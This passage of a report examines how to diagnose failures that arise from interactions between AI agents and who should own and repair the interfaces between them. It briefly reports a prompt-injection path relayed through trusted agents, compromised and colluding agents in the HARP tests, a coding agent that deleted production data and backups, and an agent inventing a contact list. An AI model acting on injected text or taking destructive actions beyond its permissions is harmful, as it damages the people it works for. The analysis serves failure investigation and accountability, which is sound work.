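This argument requires a limit on e that holds at least with high probability. Du and Chan conclude that nobody can yet provide one in general. A language model can be confident and wrong, so its error rate cannot be inferred from its stated confidence. Du and Chan also found almost no formal stability analyses of systems with a language model in the loop.

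Software can sometimes impose the limit instead. In the shop, a fixed program could calculate orders from till sales while a language model chose the margin, which the program capped at 20%. The order record would then not influence the orders. Whatever the model wrote, the shop would never buy more than 120 units while sales stayed at 100.

### The size of a sentence

Gains are easy to define for orders because the difference between two orders is a number, such as 11 for orders of 110 and 121. Sentences have no agreed measure of distance, for example between "the manager favours a discount" and "the manager approved a discount". Du and Chan ask what the quantisation error of a sentence would be, the equivalent of the rounding error when a computer stores a measurement. Without a measure of size, neither a gain nor a spectral radius has a definite value.

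An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) used embeddings to study loops of the form aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own last output. Two loops with different prompts started from the same sentence about music and ran for 50 rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model. One prompt asked for a more natural wording with the same meaning, and the other asked for a summary that negated the main idea.

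| | Rewording | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82–0.95 | Mostly 0.2–0.6 |
| Similarity to the original sentence | Settled near 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Outcome | Stayed in one region of meaning | No stable region |

Since the model was the same, the prompt caused the difference. A gain measured for an agent therefore applies to that agent with the prompt it had, and may change when the developer edits the instructions or the agent's history grows.

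The experiment does not measure a gain, however. That would require starting two runs slightly apart and checking whether they converge or diverge. Tacheny says contraction rates, which describe how quickly such runs converge, cannot be measured directly for language models but might be estimated from embeddings.

Embeddings can also miss important differences. "Order 146 units" and "order 161 units" are nearly the same sentence, so their embeddings would probably be very similar. The runaway orders might then look like a loop that had settled. It is safer to measure something tied to the harm, such as units ordered, money spent or the share of runs in which a discount goes out as approved.

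### Estimating a gain from small changes

An investigator can estimate a loop gain without knowing the agents' rules. In the ordering example, the investigator restores a saved state and runs one week with 100 in the order record, then repeats the run from the same state with 110. The resulting orders are 110 and 121, so increasing the record by 10 increases the order by 11, and the gain is 1.1. The agents must be free to respond in each run, because replaying their recorded messages would break the loop.

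Language models add noise to estimates of the gain. Suppose that orders in identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 units. With 50 runs at each starting value, the 95% margin of error on the gain would be about 0.2, so if the estimate were 1.1, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.9, which is stable, to 1.3. With 200 runs at each value, the range would narrow to about 1.0–1.2. A larger change to the record would also reduce the error, but the gain might be different for a change of that size.

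*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to committees of language model agents in 12 scenarios. The researchers removed randomness so that identical prompts produced identical discussions, then reworded the prompts slightly without changing their meaning. The discussions diverged over time and often ended in different decisions. Small changes often had less effect when each agent judged once and independently, particularly in the most sensitive scenarios. This comparison resembles the removal test and suggests that discussion amplified a sensitivity the agents already had.

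Small changes can also give a misleading estimate if the response is not smooth. Suppose the purchasing agent had to round its orders up to full pallets of 50 units. Raising the forecast from 130 to 136 would leave the order at 150, a gain of 0, but raising it one more unit to 137 would take the order to 200, a gain of 50.

A model's text changes in jumps, because the model writes either one word or another. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) examines these jumps in a five-agent committee that discussed three policy options for 20 rounds. A slight disturbance to a model's internal calculations could change a word or part of a word, which the other agents then read and responded to. Not every such change altered the final decision. An investigator should therefore try changes of several sizes, from several points in the run, and report the range of gains instead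 of one number.

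## What an interaction-level finding must contain

A loop gain shows how fast errors grow, but a developer also needs to know which connection to change and whether the change would work. A finding that replaces "agent X, step t" has to include both, in a form another investigator can check. Some recent tools use evidence about interactions without reporting it. *CoLFA* (2026) uses handoff records but still returns one responsible agent and one decisive step. *ASCon* (2026) can return several agents, each with its faulty steps and kinds of failure, but its output doesn't include what connected them.

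### The seven fields

A finding about an interaction needs seven fields. The table fills them in for the ordering example and gives the method that supplies each entry:

| Field | Entry for the ordering example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The shop discards more than 50 units in at least one of ten weeks | Losses and hazards from STPA |
| Coupling | Forecasting agent to purchasing agent, by message; purchasing agent to forecasting agent, through the "orders" field of the shop's record | Dependency graph that includes the record |
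| Type | Faulty interface; also missing feedback (no agent sees sales) and an unstable loop (gain 1.1) | Interface-swap test, control structure, loop gain |
| Change tested and its effect | With till sales in the field that the forecasting agent reads, the harm disappears and ten weeks' waste falls from about 750 units to 100 | Rerun with both agents unchanged |
| Conditions | Sales of 100 a week, a 10% margin, a record that starts at 100, ten weeks | Reruns with other values |
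| Individual breaches | None, judged by the two agents' written rules | Comparison of each action with the specification |
| Proposed repair | Separate fields for units sold and units purchased | Interface-swap test |

The finding must define the harm as a condition that anyone can check in a new run. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of 44 security evaluations calculated an "attack success rate", but they counted different events, so 60% in one could not be compared with 60% in another.

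The types in the third field can overlap. The ordering example also fits a fourth type, jointly necessary actions, because its pair index is 1. An investigator should list every type that applies, starting with the one the proposed repair removes.

Both ordering agents follow fixed rules, so one run with each version of the record is enough to measure the effect. Language models can behave differently from run to run, so measuring the effect with them takes many runs. If the harm occurs in 30 of 50 runs with the original interface and in 5 of 50 with the new one, the effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.16. Even if the harm never occurred in 50 runs with the new interface, its true rate could be as high as about 6%.

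The conditions matter because the same fault can do much more damage in one system than in another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planted communication faults in systems with three arrangements of agents. About 3% of the affected runs succeeded when agents worked in sequence or in a hierarchy, compared with 53% in a flat arrangement, mainly because agents there could get the missing evidence by another route.

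The conditions should also name the exact version of each model. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) looked for single-step repairs to failed runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. When a larger model from the same family was used to choose the repairs, the small model's success rate rose by 25 percentage points less than when the repairs were tested on the small model itself. The shortfall was 55 to 60 points when the repairs were chosen using versions of the small model with further training.

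### "No one at fault" and "not an interaction failure"

An investigator must be able to give either of these answers, and one does not imply the other:

| | Somebody broke a rule or made an error | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| **The coupling made a difference** | In the AI Village, o3 invented a contact list and a shared file prolonged the search for it | The ordering example |
| **The coupling made no difference** | A planner writes a flawed plan and the other agents carry it out | A power cut spoils the shop's stock |

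If the evidence is too thin to choose between these, the answer should be "not established". The language model judges in Audita's no-culprit test had a similar option and never used it, so offering one is not enough. Tests of attribution tools also need to include and score cases where "not established" is the correct answer.

### Describing the coupling

The closest existing format for the coupling field comes from Yang and colleagues, who describe an attack by where it enters, which interfaces it crosses and what harm results. They distinguish six interfaces:

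- admission of people, agents or data to the system
- transfer of messages
- storage of information that agents use later
- transfer and use of permissions
- group decisions, such as votes
- monitoring and intervention

In one attack, text from outside enters the system, trusted agents pass it on, and an agent with permission to run code or send email acts on it. Each step can look valid, so an investigator can see the violation only by following the whole path.

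The six interfaces are also useful for interaction failures. In the ordering example, the forecast is a message transfer and the order record is stored information. The rest of the scheme fits less well because it starts with an attacker and ends with one of seven security risks, and the example has neither.

The same review suggests that few published results could be used to fill in the field for the tested change. In 21 of the 44 evaluations, the question was whether a harm would also occur with a single agent or whether interaction made it worse, but only six ran a single agent for comparison. Another 36 results, some from the same evaluations, concerned harms with no single-agent equivalent, and only 12 included a comparison that varied the relation between agents.

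### Measuring how far harm spreads

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, measure how much a group of agents amplifies a disturbance:

amplification = harm across all agents / harm in the targeted agents

Researchers ran seven specialist agents in a simulated financial company, once normally and once with a planted disturbance, starting both runs from the same database. An agent's "harm" is how far its output differs between the two runs, as scored by a set of rules and two AI judges. Across 12 scenarios of 100 queries each, with no defence, the average ratio was 3.91 when one agent was compromised and 1.47 when several colluded.

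The numerator of these ratios includes the targeted agents, so the ratios can't fall below 1, and targeting more agents tends to lower them. The formula does not subtract the differences that would appear between two undisturbed runs. In one scenario, a defence called IntegrityGuard lowered the ratio from 3.44 to 1.52, but harm across all agents stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell only because harm in the targeted agent rose from 0.16 to 0.36. The defence did cut the attack's success rate from 44% to 6%, which the ratio does not measure. An investigator should therefore report the harm across all agents and the harm in the targeted agents as well as the ratio.

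HARP suits failures in which a group amplifies an agent's error. In the ordering example, nobody disturbed an agent, so the ratio has a zero denominator and is undefined.

### Naming several participants

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies errors first, then the agents responsible. A language model reads a complete trace and a list of statements describing possible errors, such as "an agent departed from the task's requirements". It judges whether the trace supports each statement, contradicts it or leaves it open, then names the agents responsible for each supported error. This helps with errors that are visible only by comparing several agents' logs.

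Models had difficulty matching agents to errors on Aegis-Bench, a dataset from six multi-agent frameworks. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 53.6 out of 100 for naming the right agents and 27.3 for naming the right kinds of error, but only 7.5 for pairing them correctly. The best specially trained model scored 12.2 for pairing. Newer models might do better, but even perfect output would not describe an interaction, because it would contain the same two agent–error pairs whether two agents caused an error jointly or each made it separately.

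POIROT, a method by Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, asks the system's own agents to find the fault. Each agent reviews the run, then votes privately for the components it considers faulty, which can include software, hardware and people. The researchers tested it on BLAME, their benchmark of a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a simulated trading firm. In the clinic, they planted five faults, singly or in combination, including a doctor agent that misreports a patient's pain and a parent who demands too many sessions. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified exactly the right components:

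| Method | Clinic | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| One outside evaluator | 17.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents review the run and vote independently | 63.3% | 85.3% |
| Agents read one another's reviews before voting | 58.0% | 36.3% |
| Agents also question one another | 42.0% | 66.7% |

Sharing reviews was especially harmful in the trading firm. Its data contained a harmless oddity that most reviews mentioned, and agents who read the reviews added the analyst associated with the oddity to their votes. An investigator who uses agents' accounts as evidence should therefore collect them separately.

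Each of BLAME's 11 planted faults is a component misbehaving by itself, so a case with five faults contains five separate breaches. None of the faults is in the clinic's communication channels or the trading firm's workflow or memory, although BLAME lists these as possible culprits and so comes close to covering interactions. POIROT receives the number of faulty components in advance and returns that many, so it could not return "none" in these tests. The outside evaluator could, so the comparison may have favored POIROT when there were several faults.

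### What developers must log

Developers have to record the evidence for these fields before a failure happens. For each message, Zhou and colleagues record an identifier, the sender, receiver, task, session, round, content, format, version and time. They also compare the message sent with the one delivered.

Logging only error reports would miss many failures. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% for failures in which part of a message's content was missing.

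The log should also show when each message entered the receiver's context, since the receiver can act before reading a delivered message. For shared files, the log should record every version, who wrote it and which version each agent read. Tools don't yet support all of this. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, but not yet into memory or coordination.

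To identify individual breaches, an investigator needs the instructions and permissions that applied at the time. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats permission information as a separate category of log data.

Rerunning a system requires still more information. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists the model, prompt, tool definitions, parser, stopping rule and state of the environment, and warns that setting a random seed does not guarantee that a remote model will give the same output again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes storing every model and tool response under a code calculated from the exact request, so that identical requests retrieve the stored responses and reproduce the original run. But once an investigator changes a message, later requests may no longer match the stored ones, and the agents have to run live from that point.

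Live reruns can differ for reasons unrelated to the agents. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports a case in which Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay. A saved copy of the environment avoids this problem if the investigator resets it between runs and decides in advance how it will respond to requests the agents did not make in the original run. In the same paper, restoring the recorded history up to the failure reproduced 536 failures more reliably than restarting the whole task.

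### A benchmark with faults in the couplings

No benchmark described so far plants a fault in a coupling and tests whether a tool can produce a finding like the one above. The software built by Zhou and colleagues shows how to plant such a fault. It intercepts a message after the sender writes it and before the receiver reads it, then deletes, delays, duplicates or alters it. The agents' models and tools stay the same, and fault-free runs use the same software. The researchers check that each fault reached its target, because some runs end before the fault does. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 80.2% ended in task failure.

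Most of these are transmission faults, in which the channel malfunctions. A benchmark for interaction failures would also need channels that work as designed but connect the agents badly. For example, its designers could put purchases in a field that another agent reads as sales, remove a source of feedback, or raise a loop gain above 1, while every agent follows its written rules.

Reruns could then supply the correct answers without annotators' opinions. A case would qualify if the harm occurred with the planted coupling, disappeared with the original one, and involved no breach by any agent. The benchmark should mix these cases with failures caused by one agent, failures caused by outside events, and runs with an odd but harmless coupling. A tool that always attributes failures to the interaction would then score badly.

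Findings need two separate scores. The first would measure whether the tool named the right participants, channel and direction, or correctly answered that there was no interaction failure, and the second would measure whether the proposed repair works. Canale and Soulis already score diagnoses of single agents this way, which makes it harder for a tool to score well by always naming the last step. When they forced a strong model to correct only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

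An interface repair affects the whole run, so the benchmark would have to compare complete runs with and without the repair, using the same versions of the agents. The benchmark should include new tasks, and runs long enough to expose slow loops. It should also subtract points if the system completes less of its work.

The two scores can differ. Software that capped every order at 150 units would keep the shop within its limit, but the forecasting agent would still mistake purchases for sales, and the shop would eventually discard 50 units every week. This repair would earn points for preventing the defined harm, but it would not show that the tool had found the faulty field.

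### Several repairs can work

In the ordering example, changing either agent's rule would prevent the harm, and so would splitting the field. A critic might therefore say that choosing the record is as arbitrary as choosing an agent.

The choice of repair is partly a matter of judgement, but the finding is only that a particular change had a measured effect under stated conditions. Several such findings can be true at once, because none has to identify the only cause. This is similar to how In and colleagues view faulty steps. But if two investigators test the same change under the same conditions and report different effects, at least one result is wrong, and more runs can show which.

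The finding should list every repair the investigator tested, with its side effects, such as the greater risk of running out of stock if the purchasing agent drops its margin. It should also list any untested channels, since the best repair may be in one of them.

### Blaming the interaction can hide negligence

The more serious objection is that blaming the interaction gives everybody an excuse. Rahman and colleagues mention a reported incident in which an AI coding agent had a problem with login credentials in a test environment, then deleted a company's production data and backups with a single command. They call this an "orchestration failure" and point to the agent's broad permissions and weak confirmation checks, among other factors. That description may be accurate, but it leaves out who granted the permissions and whether anyone broke a rule by doing so.

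To guard against this, the format requires an investigator who reports an interaction failure to name a channel and measure what happens when it changes. The investigator must also check every participant for breaches, including the people who built and ran the system, and cite the rule behind each breach. If a developer at the shop had known that "orders" contained purchases and had ignored an instruction to correct it, the coupling, the measured effect and the repair would stay the same, but the entry for breaches would name the developer.

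"No one at fault" therefore means only that nobody broke a rule that applied at the time. Whether someone should have written a rule for the shared record depends on who was responsible for that record.

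## Who owns an interface between agents and must repair it

In the ordering example, the finding names the shop's "orders" field as the faulty part, but neither agent has the job of maintaining that field. Being responsible for an interface can involve four separate duties:

- **specifying** it, by deciding what passes between the agents and what each value means
- **monitoring** it, by checking that the agents still use it as intended
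- **repairing** it, or stopping the system until somebody else can
- **paying** for the harm it causes

One party can hold all four, but several often share them. A shopkeeper may be the first to notice the waste, while only a software supplier can change the record and an insurer covers the loss.

### How older engineering assigns these duties

Aerospace projects use interface control documents to specify the electrical connections, message formats, units and other details of the interface between two parts that different teams are building. Both teams agree to the document, and neither may change the interface without the other's approval. This settles who specifies the interface, but somebody also has to check the finished parts against the document. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though it had a written specification for its thruster data, because nobody caught that the data didn't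 follow it.

Carmakers go further, because ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a carmaker and the supplier of a safety-related part to sign a development interface agreement. The agreement lists which company carries out each safety activity, what information the companies must give each other, and who manages safety at each company. The standard also requires arrangements for reporting safety problems once production has begun, so someone is also responsible for monitoring and repair. Contracts and liability law, not the agreement, determine who compensates an injured driver.

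Both kinds of document are written for partners who know each other in advance and parts that change slowly. Neither condition holds when an orchestrator picks another company's agent in the middle of a task. The interaction contracts described earlier can accompany such a handoff, but their "decision owner" is whoever may act on the message, not whoever maintains its format.

### Who is able to act

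Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigator may be unable to tell which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They call the last case diffuse causation, and it covers the interaction failures in this report. Better logs do not help in this case, because the outcome can only be attributed to the participating agents together. Organisations should therefore assign accountability in advance to a role, such as the system's owner, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

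Who can fill that role depends on how much governance the agents have in common. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | Who can specify the interface | Who can monitor and repair it |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations work under shared rules | The parties to the agreement, which can define common terms | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared platform for what passes between them |
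| Agents meet in an open environment | Nobody with authority over all of them, although some may adopt voluntary standards | Each organisation can only restrict or withdraw its own agents |

A company that builds a customer service agent for human customers can change tier without noticing, because a customer may instead send an agent that the company does not govern. The middle tier can also exist inside a single company, because Reid and colleagues count a division or team as an organisation if it governs its own agents. The Hugging Face incident may have involved this kind of gap between the people running OpenAI's experiment and the developers of the package store.

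Repairs become harder once an action has taken effect outside the company. In one of the report's invented examples, a company lowers its procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can correct its own software, but it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process to undo the purchase.

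The framework is based on existing research and consultations with industry, and nobody has tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures. It identifies who can act but does not establish who should. Reid and colleagues leave legal scholars and regulators to decide who should pay, and note that a victim may have nobody to claim against when causation is spread across many parties.

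### Evidence that a named owner helps

The sepsis experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues tested several ways of assigning responsibility. Starting from the ordinary team of a manager and eight coders, the researchers changed one feature at a time, typically with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement:

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's modules, with or without a focus on safety | Did not reliably close it |
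| Every coder is personally responsible for the whole system's safety | Did not reliably close it |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably close it |
| All agents share a group chat | Narrowed it for two of the more capable models |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Narrowed it modestly and inconsistently |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Worked for three of five models, unevenly for the others |
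| Safety specification and safety lead together | Closed it reliably |

Making one agent, the safety lead, answerable for the combined system worked better than making every agent answerable. Coders had instructions to fix safety problems in any module under both arrangements, so permission to act was not the main difference.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, teams with a named safety lead caught a larger share of sepsis cases than the ordinary team, by an estimated 26 percentage points. That estimate fell to 6 points after the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, so the lead seems to have helped mostly by getting an agent to check the whole system and act on the result. The safety specification raised the share by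 15 points, and the same controls barely changed that figure, so it probably just made the coders more cautious.

This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers did not assign the three behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On a second task, a news recommender, the combination of lead and specification again worked best, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients, so the safer programs cost more to use.

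A second study, *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), assigned duties to both sides of every handoff in a system with no central orchestrator. An agent that delegated a task had to keep monitoring it and step in if something went wrong. The agent that accepted the task had to complete it and report any important change. Software tracked the status of each agreement and ruled out actions that did not fit it, such as starting work before both sides had agreed.

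The researchers tested this on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office-style tasks with deliberate tool failures. They divided the tools among the agents at random, so no agent could finish alone. The responsibility score is the average of four measures: how often agents reported a failure, how often they changed course after one, how often the change worked, and how much of the task they completed. These results are for agents running on GPT-5.4:

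| Version | Task score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| Best competing method | 66.5 | 72.6 |
| Without the delegating agent's duties | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Without the receiving agent's duties | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| Without tracking the status of agreements | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| Without the message protocol | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Removing either side's duties lowered both the task score and the responsibility score, which supports giving duties to both the sender and the receiver. But removing the message protocol lowered the task score even more, so the duties were not the only reason the method worked. The responsibility score rewards behaviours that the method requires, so the task score is the fairer comparison.

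The individual measures show why monitoring and repair should be separate duties. With GPTSwarm, a competing method, agents reported 95.2% of failures and changed course after 95.0%, but only 32.5% of those changes solved the problem. With the method by Nguyen and colleagues, 67.0% of the changes solved it.

Neither study tested assigning an owner to a specific interface. Nguyen and colleagues counted a failure only when a tool or the environment returned an explicit error, and the ordering example never produces one. If agents had to investigate only after an error message, neither ordering agent would have to examine the record. An owner needs a sign of harm to watch for, such as the amount of discarded stock.

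### Liability law in December 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found it unclear whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. For multi-agent systems, the uncertainty is mostly about proof and about harm that did not result from anyone's carelessness.

#### Joint liability

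Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full compensation from any liable party, which then has to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim does not receive the share of a party that cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study with mock jurors, recommends joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused an indivisible harm. Its results suggest that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent AI deployer at fault just so the victim would be paid.

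This rule would help victims of many failures in multi-agent systems, but not when every party took reasonable care, because then nobody is liable.

Even when somebody was careless, the victim has to prove it. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, writes that most multi-agent systems keep no record of what passed between agents at each handoff. Without that record, a victim can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes the same problem when different companies supply the training data, build the model, adapt it and deploy it. The usual remedy is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

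Even complete records would not determine each party's share of liability. US courts can divide liability according to each party's relative contribution to the harm, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains. But a calculation such as the Shapley value depends on the baseline, so a court that relied on it would be setting the shares through its choice of baseline.

#### European rules

The EU AI Act contains something close to a development interface agreement. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with the suppliers of the AI tools and components inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its own obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source components are mostly exempt. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them and report serious incidents.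 These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

A written agreement works only if the provider knows its suppliers. Anita Srinivasan notes that an agent may call another company's tool while running, and then no single party can see the whole chain of decisions. The duties also do not cover ordinary business systems, such as the shop's.

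The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more relevant to paying for harm. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it must disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

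The directive's rules on components suit interaction failures well. The manufacturer of a finished product is liable if the product is defective, even if the fault lies in how its parts work together. The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective, provided the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its connection. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the larger product. Where several companies are liable, each owes the victim the full amount. So if a company sells two agents as one product and they injure somebody only in combination, the victim could claim from that company without finding a fault in either agent.

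The directive is limited because there may be no finished product if a customer connects agents from different sellers. The directive also compensates only individuals, for losses such as injury or damage to private property, so the shop could not use it to claim for discarded stock.

#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As Anita Srinivasan points out, the law does not specify how to divide liability when three companies' agents interact.

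That question doesn't arise in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack because one company ran all the agents. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state wants the court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the complaint "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

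These claims concern how OpenAI built and supervised its tests, so they do not depend on what each agent did. This approach is sensible when one organisation controls the system. But OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and set up the environment, so the case is unlikely to settle who should pay when different companies hold those roles.

### Choosing who should hold each duty

There are four main candidates. Each has a different ability to prevent harm and would respond differently to being held liable:

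| Candidate | What it can do to prevent harm | What liability would encourage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer, which puts the agents to use | Choose which agents to connect, watch the results and stop the system | Testing agents together and demanding clear specifications | It may be unable to inspect or change a supplier's agent |
| The orchestrator's operator | Record handoffs and refuse unsuitable agents | Keeping good records and choosing partners carefully | It may refuse to work with outside agents, and some systems have no orchestrator |
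| The protocol's maintainer | Correct a format for all its users at once | Removing known ambiguities | It does not control what developers put in the messages |
| A shared fund that the industry pays into | Nothing directly | Very little, unless companies with worse records pay more | Careful companies subsidise careless ones |

The deployer should normally own the interface, because it decided to combine the agents and is usually the first to see the results. It can delegate the repair to a supplier but should remain responsible for making sure it happens. If the deployer also has to pay for harm, it has a reason to write contracts that pass the cost to whichever supplier could have prevented the harm most cheaply. A small business may lack the bargaining power to get such contracts, which is one argument for making suppliers directly liable as well.

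When an orchestrator picks agents during a task, the deployer may not know which ones it used. Anita Srinivasan proposes a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. If the developer and operator are different parties, I would put the presumption on the operator, because the operator controls the logs and chooses which agents are permitted.

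 Either version would encourage good logging, because the defendant would need those records to show that the fault lay elsewhere.

Protocol maintainers are poor candidates for liability. MCP and A2A let developers decide what most fields mean, so their maintainers could not have known that a shop would use "orders" for two different things. Making them liable for such errors might also discourage people from publishing open standards. They should still have to define the protocol's own fields and correct faults that users report.

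A shared fund makes the most sense in open environments, where a victim may be unable to identify a liable company or collect from it. Oil importers already finance international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests another model, corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. Treating a group of agents this way would spare the victim from proving each agent's share of the blame. But unlike a firm, a group of agents from different companies may exist for only one task and have no assets or people to act for it, so somebody would have to register and fund the group before it did any harm.

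### Assigning the ordering example's interface

The shop's "orders" field is a useful test because no agent broke a rule. The table assigns the four duties in two versions of the example. In one, the shop runs the whole system itself. In the other, it buys the forecasting agent, the purchasing agent and the record software from three suppliers.

| Duty | The shop runs everything | Three suppliers |
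|---|---|---|
| Specify | The manager defines "units sold" and "units purchased" | The shop and its suppliers agree on the definitions in writing |
| Monitor | The manager compares orders with sales and waste each week | The shop does, because the suppliers do not see its waste |
| Repair | The manager has the field split in two | The record's supplier splits the field, and the shop suspends automatic orders until then |
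| Pay | The shop | The shop, unless a contract passes the cost to a supplier |

With three suppliers, the written agreement matters most for the repair, because each supplier could truthfully reply that its product works as specified, and all three could wait for another to act, as the steelworks departments did when they left a signal broken. If the record's supplier cannot split the field, the agreement should name somebody to connect the forecasting agent to the till instead.

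In a third version, an orchestrator hires an outside purchasing agent each week. The shop still has to watch its waste, but the orchestrator's operator should confirm how each agent interprets "orders" before connecting them. If the operator can't find out, it should not connect them.

Monitoring can be simple. If the manager had to investigate whenever the shop discarded more than 20 units, the 21 units discarded in week 2 would require an investigation three weeks before the harm occurs. A manager who had accepted that duty before week 1 and ignored the figure would have breached it. The finding would then list the manager's breach under individual breaches instead of "none", but the faulty field and its repair would be the same.
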